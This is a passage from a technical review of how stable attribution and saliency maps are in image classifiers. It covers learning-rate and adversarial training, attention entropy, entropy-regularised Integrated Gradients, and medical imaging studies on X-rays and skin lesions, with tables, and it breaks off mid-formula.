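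| Network and data | Input gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | DeepLIFT | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNette | 0.61 → 0.10 | 0.12 → 0.04 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.22 → 0.05 | 0.10 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.01 |
| ResNet-34, STL-10 | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.28 → 0.17 | 0.15 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.07 | 0.10 → 0.04 | 0.05 → 0.12 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 → 0.24 | 0.35 → 0.23 | 0.11 → 0.14 | 0.27 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.13 | 0.16 → 0.05 |
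| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 0.29 → 0.15 | 0.30 → 0.16 | 0.10 → 0.11 | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.21 → 0.15 |
| ViT-Tiny, STL-10 | 0.69 → 0.65 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.39 → 0.47 | 0.38 → 0.53 | 0.09 → 0.18 | 0.45 → 0.45 |

The plain gradient and gradient times input became more stable on all five networks. Grad-CAM became more stable on four, which suggests that a change in training can stabilize late-layer maps as well as pixel-level ones. Integrated Gradients became more stable on only two, but its sensitivity was already low at the start on every network except the transformer trained on STL-10.

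That transformer gained almost nothing under any method. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this to the lack of data, since transformers need many examples to train well. It may also have gained little partly because its "large" rate was only twice the ordinary one, 0.1 instead of 0.05, and the classifier's rate fell to 0.01, whereas the rate on ResNet-50 had risen a hundredfold. Adversarial training did help on STL-10, lowering the transformer's sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.52 for the plain gradient and from 0.39 to 0.26 for Integrated Gradients.

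The gradient penalty is a more direct test of transfer because it uses the plain gradient in training. On ResNet-50, it lowered sensitivity by 82% for the plain gradient and by about 60% for Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, but by only 20% for Integrated Gradients (from 0.10 to 0.08). On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it failed even for the plain gradient, whose sensitivity rose from 0.35 to 0.57.

All these numbers depend on a rather weak attack, which takes 10 steps, compared with 300 in the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues. To avoid replacing ReLU during the search, Mehrpanah and colleagues explain the log-probability instead of the class score, which gives the search some curvature to use. But as with SSR, that curvature comes only from the softmax function, so the search still can't account for the jumps between flat pieces. With two classes, the gradient of the log-probability would keep the same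 direction throughout a piece, and with ten, its direction changes only as probability shifts among the nine other classes.

Their results for random changes add to this doubt. On the ordinary ResNet-50, the sensitivity of gradient times input was 0.25 under random noise and 0.12 under the attack. For Integrated Gradients it was 0.20 and 0.10. The worst-case sensitivity can't be lower than the average over the same range of changes, so either the random changes were larger (their size isn't stated) or the attack fell well short of finding the worst case.

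Random noise also changes some of the conclusions. On ResNet-50, the large learning rate still lowered the plain gradient's sensitivity from 0.23 to 0.15, but Grad-CAM's rose from 0.01 to 0.05 and guided backpropagation's from 0.07 to 0.11. On ViT-B/16, sensitivity fell from 0.05 to 0.01 for the plain gradient, gradient times input and guided backpropagation, and was 0.01 or below for the other three methods with either learning rate.

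The significance tests account for variation between images but not between training runs. Ivankay and colleagues found large differences in stability between networks that differed only in their starting weights, so some of the smaller gaps here could disappear with retraining.

### Why attention maps respond differently

In a standard transformer, a softmax turns scores $s_i$ into attention weights,

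$$A_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

so the weights are positive and always sum to 1. Their entropy, $-\sum_i A_i \ln A_i$, is 0 when one patch gets everything and $\ln n$ when all $n$ patches get the same.

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that this entropy limits how far an attention map can move. Suppose there are two patches and the entropy can't fall below 0.61. Then neither weight can exceed 0.7, so the largest possible change is from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.7), a distance of 0.57. If the entropy can fall to 0.33, the weights can go from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), a distance of 1.13. If the entropy had to stay at its maximum, the weights would always be equal and the map couldn't change.

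Training with a large learning rate tends to lower the entropy of the attention weights. It makes the matrices that produce the scores larger, which spreads the scores apart. Scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while scores of 3 and 0 give 0.95 and 0.05. The same training that flattens the loss thus allows larger changes in the attention weights.

Their Proposition 2 goes further and states that sensitivity itself rises as the lowest attainable entropy falls, but the proof covers only the largest change that the entropy allows. Low entropy therefore makes instability possible but doesn't cause it. For example, a layer that gives 90% of its attention to the same patch for every image has low entropy and a stable map.

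They tested five attention-based methods: the last layer's attention weights, the mean over all layers, attention rollout, attention flow (which treats the layers as a network of pipes and calculates how much can flow from each patch), and a combination of attention with gradients. The table shows sensitivity before and after the switch to a large learning rate. The "kernelised" rows are for a modified transformer without softmax. The ImageNette rows are for ViT-B/16 and the others for ViT-Tiny.

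| Data and type of attention | Last layer | Mean | Rollout | Flow | Attention with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, softmax | 0.14 → 0.14 | 0.03 → 0.11 | 0.12 → 0.35 | 0.19 → 0.40 | 0.03 → 0.04 |
| ImageNette, kernelised | 0.47 → 0.33 | 0.09 → 0.09 | 0.29 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.15 | 0.73 → 1.01 |
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 0.91 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.34 | 0.70 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 1.01 → 0.85 |
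| CIFAR-10, kernelised | 0.52 → 0.25 | 0.29 → 0.18 | 0.85 → 0.74 | 0.36 → 0.26 | 1.14 → 1.22 |
| STL-10, softmax | 0.23 → 0.31 | 0.15 → 0.17 | 0.41 → 0.44 | 0.45 → 0.47 | 0.44 → 0.47 |
| STL-10, kernelised | 0.04 → 0.01 | 0.03 → 0.08 | 0.12 → 0.61 | 0.08 → 0.10 | 0.69 → 1.22 |

The attack on attention maps took 50 steps, each larger than the steps in the attack on gradient maps, so the two sets of sensitivities aren't comparable.

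On ImageNette with softmax, the large learning rate made the network's gradient maps more stable, but it did not help any attention-based method and nearly tripled rollout's sensitivity. The gradient penalty had almost the same effect, with sensitivities of 0.23 for the last layer, 0.12 for the mean, 0.30 for rollout and 0.40 for flow. Sharpness-aware minimisation changed little. Adversarial training slightly improved four of the five attention-based methods, for example lowering the last layer's sensitivity from 0.14 to 0.10, so some gain can carry over to softmax attention.

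Entropy is a plausible explanation for this pattern. Averaged over the layers, it was 5.26 in the ordinary network, which corresponds to equal attention to about 193 of the image's 196 patches, and 5.03 with the large learning rate, which corresponds to about 153. The ordinary network's attention maps were therefore stable partly because they were almost uniform. The large learning rate made them more selective as well as less stable, and a user might reasonably prefer a selective map that changes somewhat to a stable one that doesn't single out any patches. Raising the softmax temperature would have the opposite effect, because it evens out the weights, which makes the map more stable but less informative.

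The CIFAR-10 results fit the theory less well. The large learning rate made three of the five methods more stable even with softmax, and the last layer's sensitivity fell from 0.91 to 0.00. The two versions with the lowest average entropy, those with the large learning rate and with sharpness-aware minimisation, had the most stable last-layer maps, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The entropies differ only in the fifth decimal place, so these results are weak evidence about entropy, but they are better evidence that softmax doesn't always prevent a gain. A sensitivity of 0.00 could also mean that the last layer's map no longer depends on the image, which would make its stability worthless.

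### Taking the softmax out

Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax with kernelised attention to test whether normalisation causes the problem. In each layer, a patch has a query vector and a key vector, and the score between two patches is the product of one's query and the other's key. Kernelised attention first passes the entries of both vectors through a function such as GELU, then uses their product directly as the weight. The weights no longer have to sum to 1, so one can increase without the others decreasing.

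With this change, the large learning rate lowered sensitivity for three of the five methods on ImageNette and four on CIFAR-10. Combining attention with gradients made the maps less stable on all three datasets. On STL-10, only the last layer improved, while rollout's sensitivity rose from 0.12 to 0.61. The paper again attributes this to the shortage of data, because the large rate reduced curvature on the training images but not reliably on new ones.

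The gain also required GELU. With ReLU, Softplus, cosine similarity or ELU+1 (another smooth relative of ReLU), sensitivity increased as the weights moved away from an even spread, much as it did with softmax. GELU and Softplus have similar shapes, and nobody has explained why they behave differently here. Removing the normalisation is therefore not enough for attention maps to benefit. The researchers call it a necessary condition, but the improvements with softmax on CIFAR-10 suggest that it isn't always necessary.

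The kernelised network isn't a practical remedy, and Mehrpanah and colleagues present it only as a way to isolate the effect of normalisation. After training with a large learning rate on ImageNette, four of its five attention maps were still less stable than those of the ordinary softmax network. It also can't reuse the weights of existing pretrained transformers, which most people start from. All the networks in the study were trained from scratch on small datasets, so it remains open whether fine-tuning a pretrained transformer at a large learning rate would make even its gradient maps more stable.

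### Noise added to the weights

The same attribution method can also have very different baseline stability on different networks. In *A Comparative Analysis of Explainable AI (XAI) Techniques*, Chakraborty, Dipto and colleagues (2026) compared a small convolutional network with VGG16 on photographs of cats and dogs. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the trained weights and compared the 10% highest-scored pixels before and after.

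The reported score is the number of shared pixels divided by the number that appear in either set. Grad-CAM scored 0.64 on VGG16 but about 0.06 on the small network, which means the maps shared 78% and 11% of their top-k pixels. Two unrelated maps would share 10%, so on the small network the noise destroyed nearly all the information in the ranking. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored about 0.08 on both networks. LIME scored 0.19 on VGG16 and, according to the main text, 0.12 on the small network.

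Depth may not explain Grad-CAM's advantage on VGG16. That network was pretrained on ImageNet and then trained for 5 passes through the pet photographs, while the small network was trained from scratch for 300. Noise of the same absolute size can also do more damage to a network with smaller weights. The experiment changes the model instead of the input, so it doesn't measure stability as defined here.

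Faithfulness also varied with the network. Chakraborty and colleagues blacked out the 10% of pixels that each method ranked highest. On VGG16, accuracy fell furthest with Grad-CAM's pixels, to 35%. On the small network, it fell furthest with LIME's, to 44%, and only to 76% with Grad-CAM's. A method's result on one architecture is therefore a poor guide to its result on another, even before any stability training.

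### Stabilising the attribution method instead

If stability training has to be repeated and tuned for each architecture, it may be easier to change the attribution method. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, do this with a method that works on any differentiable network without retraining. Like Integrated Gradients, it moves from a black image to the input in small steps. At step $k$, the output changes by $\Delta f_k$, and the method divides this change among the features:

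$$\phi_i = \sum_k w_{i,k}\, \Delta f_k, \qquad w_{i,k} = \frac{e^{g_{i,k}^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_{j,k}^2/\tau}}$$

Here $g_{i,k}$ is the gradient for feature $i$ at step $k$, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how evenly the method divides the change among features. For two features with gradients 2 and 1, the shares are 73% and 27% at $\tau = 3$, the recommended setting, and 51% and 49% at $\tau = 100$. A sudden jump in the gradient therefore changes the map less at a higher temperature. The weights sum to 1 at every step, so the scores still add up to the total change in the output.

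Myana and colleagues tested it on eleven convolutional and transformer networks. For six of them, they made 50 random changes to each of 100 ImageNet photographs and recorded the largest relative change in the map, divided by the relative change in the input. Blur Integrated Gradients, which starts from a blurred image instead of a black one, came second on all six:

| Network | Integrated Gradients | Blur Integrated Gradients | Entropy-regularised |
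|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 30.3 | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| EfficientNet | 18.8 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| MobileNetV4 | 23.1 | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| ViT-Base | 20.6 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| EVA-02 | 134.2 | 11.7 | 1.6 |
| DeiT3 | 42.1 | 9.6 | 0.8 |

The improvement appeared on every network, but its size didn't follow the type of architecture. The lead over Blur Integrated Gradients was smallest on ViT-Base, at 1.4 times, and largest on DeiT3, at nearly 13 times, though both are transformers.

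The paper's main claim, an improvement of up to four orders of magnitude over Integrated Gradients, is based on absolute rather than relative changes. On ResNet101, the largest absolute change fell by a factor of about 8,000, while the relative measure fell by a factor of 28. Most of the 8,000-fold drop is probably due to the new method's much smaller scores.

Even the relative measure can flatter this method. When the squared gradients are small compared with $\tau$, each of the $N$ features gets a weight of roughly

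$$w_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{g_i^2 - \overline{g^2}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\overline{g^2}$ is the average squared gradient. This is an equal share plus a small correction. The equal share makes the map long without saying anything about the features, so a change in the correction looks small by comparison. If a map goes from (1.00, 1.01) to (1.01, 1.00), its relative change is only 1%, but the ranking has reversed. A higher temperature shrinks the correction without changing the order of the features, so in this regime it would improve the relative score and leave top-k intersection and Kendall's tau almost as they were.

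The same approximation would explain why faithfulness hardly changed. In tests that add or remove pixels in order of their scores, the new method beat the strongest alternative by only 0.44% on average, and those tests depend only on the ranking. Changing the attribution method doesn't change the network, so LIME or plain-gradient explanations of the same network don't improve.

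## Does it work in medical imaging?

Medical scans consist of pixels, so training objectives designed for photographs can run on them unchanged, but other differences could affect the result. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, suspect that telling diseases apart depends more on small changes in texture than classifying photographs does, and they note that medical datasets are usually far smaller. The black image that Integrated Gradients often uses as a baseline can also fail. Melanomas are dark, so they differ little from that baseline and get scores close to zero.

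Many medical studies of stable explanations test only networks with ordinary training. They measure $s_B(f_0)$ but have no stability-trained network $f_A$ to compare it with, so they show how much room there is for improvement but not whether stability training produces any.

### Chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that whether a network's explanations are stable depends on the attribution method. They trained three convolutional networks, all starting from ImageNet weights, to classify chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 or lung opacity. Training changed only the final classifier for the first ten passes through the data, then changed the other layers too for the next ten. They compared each X-ray's attribution map after pass 8 with its map after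 pass 19.

They used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times, so a change in the map can't come from a change in the predicted class.

Their two attribution methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, both combine a late layer's feature maps with gradients. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i, j)$ and $g^k_{ij}$ the gradient of the class score with respect to it. The maps are

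$$\text{LayerCAM}_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})\, A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad \text{Grad-CAM++}_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k\, A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

LayerCAM weights each position in a feature map separately, while Grad-CAM++ gives the whole map a single weight $w_k$. Grad-CAM++ computes this weight from the gradients at all positions, using higher-order derivatives to weight each position's contribution. If a feature map is active across both lungs but has a positive gradient only in the left one, LayerCAM highlights the left lung and Grad-CAM++ highlights both.

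The main measure, overlap, keeps the positions that score at least a fifth of the map's maximum, then divides the area that the two maps share by the area that they cover together. Elangovan and Ting also report the Pearson correlation between the full maps and the shift in the map's centre of gravity, as a fraction of the image diagonal:

| Attribution method and network | Overlap | Correlation | Shift |
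|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM, DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.096 |
| LayerCAM, ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.101 |
| LayerCAM, InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.090 |
| Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 | 0.690 | 0.345 | 0.100 |
| Grad-CAM++, ResNet50V2 | 0.383 | 0.506 | 0.138 |
| Grad-CAM++, InceptionV3 | 0.643 | 0.386 | 0.136 |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. All three networks had an AUC above 0.99 after fine-tuning, so their predictive performance does not reflect this difference.

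### How firm is the reversal?

The overlaps in the table are weighted averages over the five classes. The separate results for the two leading networks are less dramatic:

| Class and its weight | LayerCAM, DenseNet201 | LayerCAM, InceptionV3 | Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 | Grad-CAM++, InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 0.235 | 0.833 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.622 |
| Pneumonia, 0.087 | 0.711 | 0.774 | 0.677 | 0.606 |
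| Tuberculosis, 0.528 | 0.617 | 0.775 | 0.615 | 0.688 |
| COVID-19, 0.089 | 0.825 | 0.720 | 0.818 | 0.404 |
| Lung opacity, 0.062 | 0.695 | 0.767 | 0.691 | 0.725 |

For pneumonia, the two networks switch order between the methods, but in the other four classes the same network leads under both. ResNet50V2 comes last in every class under both methods.

Elangovan and Ting weight each class by the inverse of its frequency so that common classes don't dominate the average. But they first average within each class, which already removes the effect of class size, so the weights give the rarest class the most influence. Tuberculosis makes up 4% of the test images but more than half of the weighted average. With equal weights, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM would shrink from 0.078 to 0.032, while DenseNet201's lead under Grad-CAM++ would grow from 0.047 to 0.127. In their own paired test, which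 counts every image equally, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM is only 0.019, and they call the effect negligible. It is therefore safer to say that the two networks are about equally stable under LayerCAM and that DenseNet201 is more stable under Grad-CAM++.

How much the choice of attribution method matters clearly depends on the network, and this broader claim is better supported than the reversal. Switching from LayerCAM to Grad-CAM++ lowered InceptionV3's overlap in all five classes, by between 0.04 and 0.32, while DenseNet201's overlap never fell by more than 0.034.

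The choice of measure matters at least as much. ResNet50V2 is the most stable network under both methods when stability is measured by correlation, although Elangovan and Ting describe its result as a universal failure. InceptionV3 has the highest overlap under LayerCAM but also the lowest correlation. This may be because its maps cover most of the image. Two unrelated areas that each fill 85% of an image would have an overlap of 0.74 by chance, however different the scores inside them were.

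The experiment also keeps the X-ray the same and changes the network, so it doesn't measure stability as defined here. At pass 8 the networks still used filters learned from everyday photographs, and fine-tuning is supposed to replace these with filters suited to lungs. A faithful map should change when that happens. InceptionV3 also improved more between the two checkpoints. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.77 to 0.97, while DenseNet201's stayed at about 0.94. A large overlap could therefore mean that the explanations are reliable, or that fine-tuning changed little.

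Elangovan and Ting suggest reasons for the differences between networks. In DenseNet201, every layer receives the output of all earlier layers in its block, which may lead the network to reuse features. InceptionV3 runs filters of several sizes in parallel, and these paths may change independently. ResNet50V2 has shortcuts around its layers, which may let features move more freely. Elangovan and Ting call these ideas hypotheses, and their experiment can't test them because the three networks differ in too many other ways.

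### Is one attribution method enough?

One of the three objections Elangovan and Ting answer is that a hospital could pick the attribution method best suited to its network and test only that one. They reply that no accepted procedure exists for matching methods to networks, and that Grad-CAM is common in medical imaging mostly by convention. The objection is still partly valid, because a hospital that always shows doctors the same kind of map only needs to know how stable that kind is. Their position allows for this, provided the claim of stability names the method. They worry that a hospital might approve InceptionV3 based on LayerCAM maps and later show doctors Grad-CAM++ maps, so they want regulators to record the attribution method and require new validation if it changes.

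Elangovan and Ting's filtering shows that the maps change even when every diagnosis is correct. They argue that this matters because doctors lose trust when the highlighted region moves, though others may hold that correct diagnoses are enough. The result doesn't establish that the change is a fault, since the network may really use different evidence after fine-tuning.

A third group expects methods to disagree because they measure different things. Elangovan and Ting largely accept this and argue that if LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ measure different things, stability under one is weak evidence of stability under the other. By the same reasoning, a gain from stability training under LayerCAM would not establish a gain even under the closely related Grad-CAM++. But two such similar methods can't show how large the gap would be for LIME, SHAP or attention maps, which Elangovan and Ting leave to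 future work.

### Noise and attacks on ordinarily trained networks

*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues) comes closer to the usual definition of stability because it changes the image and keeps the network fixed. It tests four convolutional networks and four vision transformers on photographs of skin lesions, chest X-rays of children and retinal scans.

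Each attribution method was tested on 100 images with a top-k attack that could change each pixel by at most 2/255. The tests also included reduced contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise, all of which can occur in hospitals.

They compared the maps by structural similarity, by ordinary distance and by a new measure of their own, $\rho$. To compute $\rho$, they blur both maps with a 3-by-3 average and rescale each so that its scores add up to 1, which gives two distributions, $D_a$ and $D_b$. Then

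$$\rho = 1 - \mathrm{JSD}(D_a, D_b)$$

where the Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all. The blur is meant to forgive small shifts, but it also makes unrelated maps look alike. Suppose each of two maps gives equal scores to a random half of the pixels and zero to the rest. Before the blur $\rho$ would be about 0.5, and afterwards about 0.96. A high $\rho$ can therefore mean only that both maps are spread evenly. This may explain why the plain gradient on ResNet-50 had a $\rho$ of 0.75 on attacked skin images but a structural similarity of only 0.29.

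For convolutional networks, Repetto and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad resists the attack best on all measures. By structural similarity, it came first or tied for first in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and dataset. By $\rho$, it came first in only six, and the plain gradient in four. These are the structural similarities for ResNet-50 on skin lesions:

| Attribution method | Attack | Lower contrast | JPEG | Speckle |
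|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| FinerCAM | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

(FinerCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that emphasises what separates the predicted class from similar ones.)

Explanations from the three Grad-CAM methods hardly change when contrast is lowered but change a lot under the attack. SmoothGrad's score stays almost the same whatever happens to the image. Its own random noise is a likely cause. If two runs on the same unaltered photograph already had a similarity of about 0.62, SmoothGrad would score about that in every column, and stability training could do little to raise it.

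JPEG compression and speckle noise also changed many predictions. ResNet-50's accuracy on skin lesions fell from 91% to 77% with JPEG compression and to 73% with speckle noise. Repetto and colleagues compared maps for all test images, so some comparisons are between maps for different diagnoses. Lower contrast is the cleaner test because it reduced accuracy by only one point.

The attack may also have been weaker on some networks than on others. ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG16 use ReLU, which earlier attacks had to replace with a smooth function. The published algorithm does not include this step. The fourth convolutional network, ConvNeXt, already has smooth activations. On skin lesions, the plain gradient's $\rho$ was 0.49 on ConvNeXt and 0.70 to 0.75 on the other three, which would fit with the search working better on a smooth network.

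On the transformers, Repetto and colleagues tested two other methods. AttnLRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation to attention layers. LibraGrad changes how gradients flow backward through a transformer, and they combined it with Grad-CAM++. For a standard vision transformer on skin lesions, the scores were:

| Method and measure | Attack | Lower contrast | JPEG | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
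| AttnLRP, structural similarity | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| LibraGrad, structural similarity | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| AttnLRP, $\rho$ | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| LibraGrad, $\rho$ | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

AttnLRP is more stable under the attack by both measures. Under the other three changes, which method is more stable depends on the measure. AttnLRP's high scores don't show that transformers give more stable explanations than convolutional networks, because no attribution method was run on both.

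The starting points differ so much that the same training could appear to work well or badly depending on the attribution method. AttnLRP on this transformer has almost no room to improve under attack, while the plain gradient on ResNet-50 has a lot. Repetto and colleagues propose training for consistent explanations as future work.

### Retraining and new cameras

Retraining a network may also change the map a doctor sees. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) compared maps from networks with the same architecture (repeatability) and from networks with different ones (reproducibility). According to Elangovan and Ting, XRAI, a method that scores whole regions using Integrated Gradients, had the highest repeatability on InceptionV3 but performed differently on DenseNet-121, and reproducibility between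 architectures was consistently low. Stability training always involves retraining, so a new map for the same scan may come from the new objective or simply from a new run.

Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, trained a network mainly on images from dermatoscopes, which magnify the skin, and tested it on smartphone photographs. Its F1 score, averaged over four diagnoses, fell from 74% to 55%. In a separate audit on clinical photographs, they measured how much small changes to the image altered the Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients maps.

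They treated the audit of the maps only as descriptive evidence and did not use it to decide which cases to refer to a specialist. They did not measure localisation because they had no verified outlines of the lesions. This network, too, was not trained for stable explanations; its training addressed class imbalance and differences between patient groups.

### Adversarial training on skin lesions

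Two of the training methods described earlier were tested for stability on medical data. Certified training guaranteed limits on the gradient for small medical images but reduced accuracy somewhat, and R2ET gave mixed results on retinal scans. The adversarial training studies below mainly test whether the maps look better.

Margeloiu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish melanoma, ordinary moles and benign keratosis, using 800 training images of each. Their adversarial training limits the total length of the change to an image, $\|\delta\|$, instead of the change to each pixel. Their suggested limit of 4 corresponds to about 2.6 intensity levels out of 255 if the change is spread evenly over the image.

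They judged the maps by eye, asking whether the highlighted area lay mainly on the lesion. They rejected the existing numerical tests because those alter the input, which they thought made less sense for networks trained on altered inputs. They therefore assessed localisation only informally, and they did not compare maps before and after a small change.

With adversarial training, maps from the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients both looked sharper and concentrated on the lesion. For Integrated Gradients, this held with two baselines, random noise and the image plus noise. In one melanoma, the map followed the variation in colour that doctors look for.

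Margeloiu and colleagues also report positive results for perturbation-based methods in the main text, but the results in their appendix are less encouraging. Their occlusion maps, made by covering patches of 50 by 50 pixels, located the lesion well across several images at a training strength of 4.5 but were not coherent at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5. Grad-CAM gave an informative map for the network trained at a strength of 1.5, but for most of the other adversarially trained networks it also highlighted healthy skin.

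This is a problem for transfer because each network is trained at only one strength, and a strength that suits occlusion may not suit Grad-CAM. With so few images and no numerical score, it is also hard to tell whether the best of the several settings is a real optimum or a result of chance.

Even plain gradient maps depended on the training strength. In one image, the network trained at a strength of 1 mostly highlighted hairs, and stronger training moved the highlight to the lesion. Maps became very noisy at strengths of 8 and above. The clearest setting differed from image to image, so Margeloiu and colleagues suggest choosing the strength separately for each image. That would mean explaining each patient's diagnosis with a different network, chosen by how convincing its map looked.

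They also found that networks they trained identically except for the random seed had visibly different maps. Some of the apparent effect of training strength could therefore be variation between runs.

In a further experiment, the researchers froze the early layers of an adversarially trained network and continued with ordinary training on the rest. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the gradient maps became less noisy. They conjecture that clear maps depend mostly on robust early layers. It is uncertain whether the maps would remain stable after this ordinary training, because nothing in it penalises a large gradient or high curvature.

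### Better predictions under attack, clearer maps

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (*On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, 2022) tested adversarial training on chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans, using residual networks with 8 to 50 layers. They measured accuracy under attack and inspected the attribution maps by eye. Adversarial training made the maps focus more on the relevant anatomy, especially in the larger networks.

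The network with the clearest maps did not always make the most robust predictions. The 50-layer network produced more concentrated maps than the 8-layer network, but it correctly classified only 61% of attacked chest X-rays, compared with 82% for the smaller network. Adversarial training also lowered the 50-layer network's accuracy on unaltered images, from 97% to 90% on chest X-rays and from 95% to 89% on retinal scans.

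Rodriguez and colleagues compared maps before and after an attack, but the attack was designed to change the diagnosis, so it was not an attribution attack. They noticed that some maps of an ordinarily trained 50-layer network hardly changed, even though the network is very vulnerable to such attacks. In such a case, a doctor who relied on changes in the map to detect an attack would get no warning.

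### Radiologists rate the maps

The largest test with doctors comes from Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*. They trained a ResNet-50 on about 191,000 chest X-rays, 3,081 images from knee MRI scans and 6,691 patches from lung CT scans. The maps show the gradient of the loss at each pixel.

Besides ordinary and adversarial training, they tried a variant with two sets of batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network. One set, with parameters $\gamma$, handles original images. The other, with parameters $\gamma'$, handles altered ones. All other weights $\theta$ are shared:

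$$\min_{\theta, \gamma, \gamma'} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \ell(x, y; \theta, \gamma) + \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x + \delta, y; \theta, \gamma') \Big]$$

Six radiologists rated 100 images from each dataset. A score of 0 meant that the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the disease, and 5 meant that they pointed to it clearly. The average ratings were:

| Images | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, two sets of normalisation |
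|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The improvement is large, but even the best average ratings fall between 2 (a doubtful connection with the disease) and 3 (a definite but partial connection). The ratings are expert judgements of localisation and usefulness. Han and colleagues did not measure stability, and they say it is still an open question whether such maps help doctors make better diagnoses.

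Extra variety in the training images doesn't explain the whole gain. In a separate comparison, one radiologist rated 100 chest X-rays. Networks trained with random pixel noise scored 1.14 and 1.35, compared with 2.14 for adversarial training.

Han and colleagues explain the clearer maps by approximating the loss at the altered image:

$$\ell(x + \delta, y) \approx \ell(x, y) + \delta^\top \nabla_x \ell + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H\, \delta$$

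Here $H$ is the Hessian of the loss. When every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, the middle term becomes $\epsilon \|\nabla_x \ell\|_1$, which is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. Adversarial training therefore penalises this sum, which favours maps with a few large values and many near zero. The last term penalises curvature, which should make gradient maps more stable.

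The second set of normalisation layers complicates that argument. The penalty applies to the network with $\gamma'$, while a patient's unaltered scan goes through the network with $\gamma$. Han and colleagues report that the loss surface changes dramatically between the two, and they think accuracy is preserved because the surface is less smoothed under $\gamma$. With the second set, they found no significant difference in AUC from ordinary training, whereas plain adversarial training lost accuracy on the two smaller datasets. If the maps the radiologists liked best came from the network with $\gamma$, they came from a less smooth function than the maps from plain adversarial training, so they could be clearer to a doctor but also change more easily when the scan changes slightly.

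## How should a claim of transfer be tested?

The same two attribution maps can count as nearly identical or completely different, depending on how a test compares them. The score also depends on how the test searches for altered inputs and on the network's starting weights. A reported gain under a new attribution method may therefore come from the test rather than the training.

### Small shifts in the map

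Top-k intersection and rank correlation compare maps pixel by pixel. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, a 2024 conference paper, argue that this counts harmless shifts as failures. Suppose the three highest-scored pixels of a 5-by-5 map form a short line, which then moves to the right by one column or by three:

| Row | Original map | Moved one column | Moved three columns |
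|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ □ | □ □ □ □ □ | □ □ □ □ □ |
| 2 | □ ■ □ □ □ | □ □ ■ □ □ | □ □ □ □ ■ |
| 3 | □ ■ □ □ □ | □ □ ■ □ □ | □ □ □ □ ■ |
| 4 | □ ■ □ □ □ | □ □ ■ □ □ | □ □ □ □ ■ |
| 5 | □ □ □ □ □ | □ □ □ □ □ | □ □ □ □ □ |

The top-3 intersection with the original is 0 in both cases. Kamath and colleagues propose a family of measures called LENS, which also accept near misses. Let $S$ be the top $k$ pixels before the change, $T$ the top $k$ afterwards, and $N_w(S)$ all the pixels inside squares of width $2w+1$ centred on the pixels of $S$. Then

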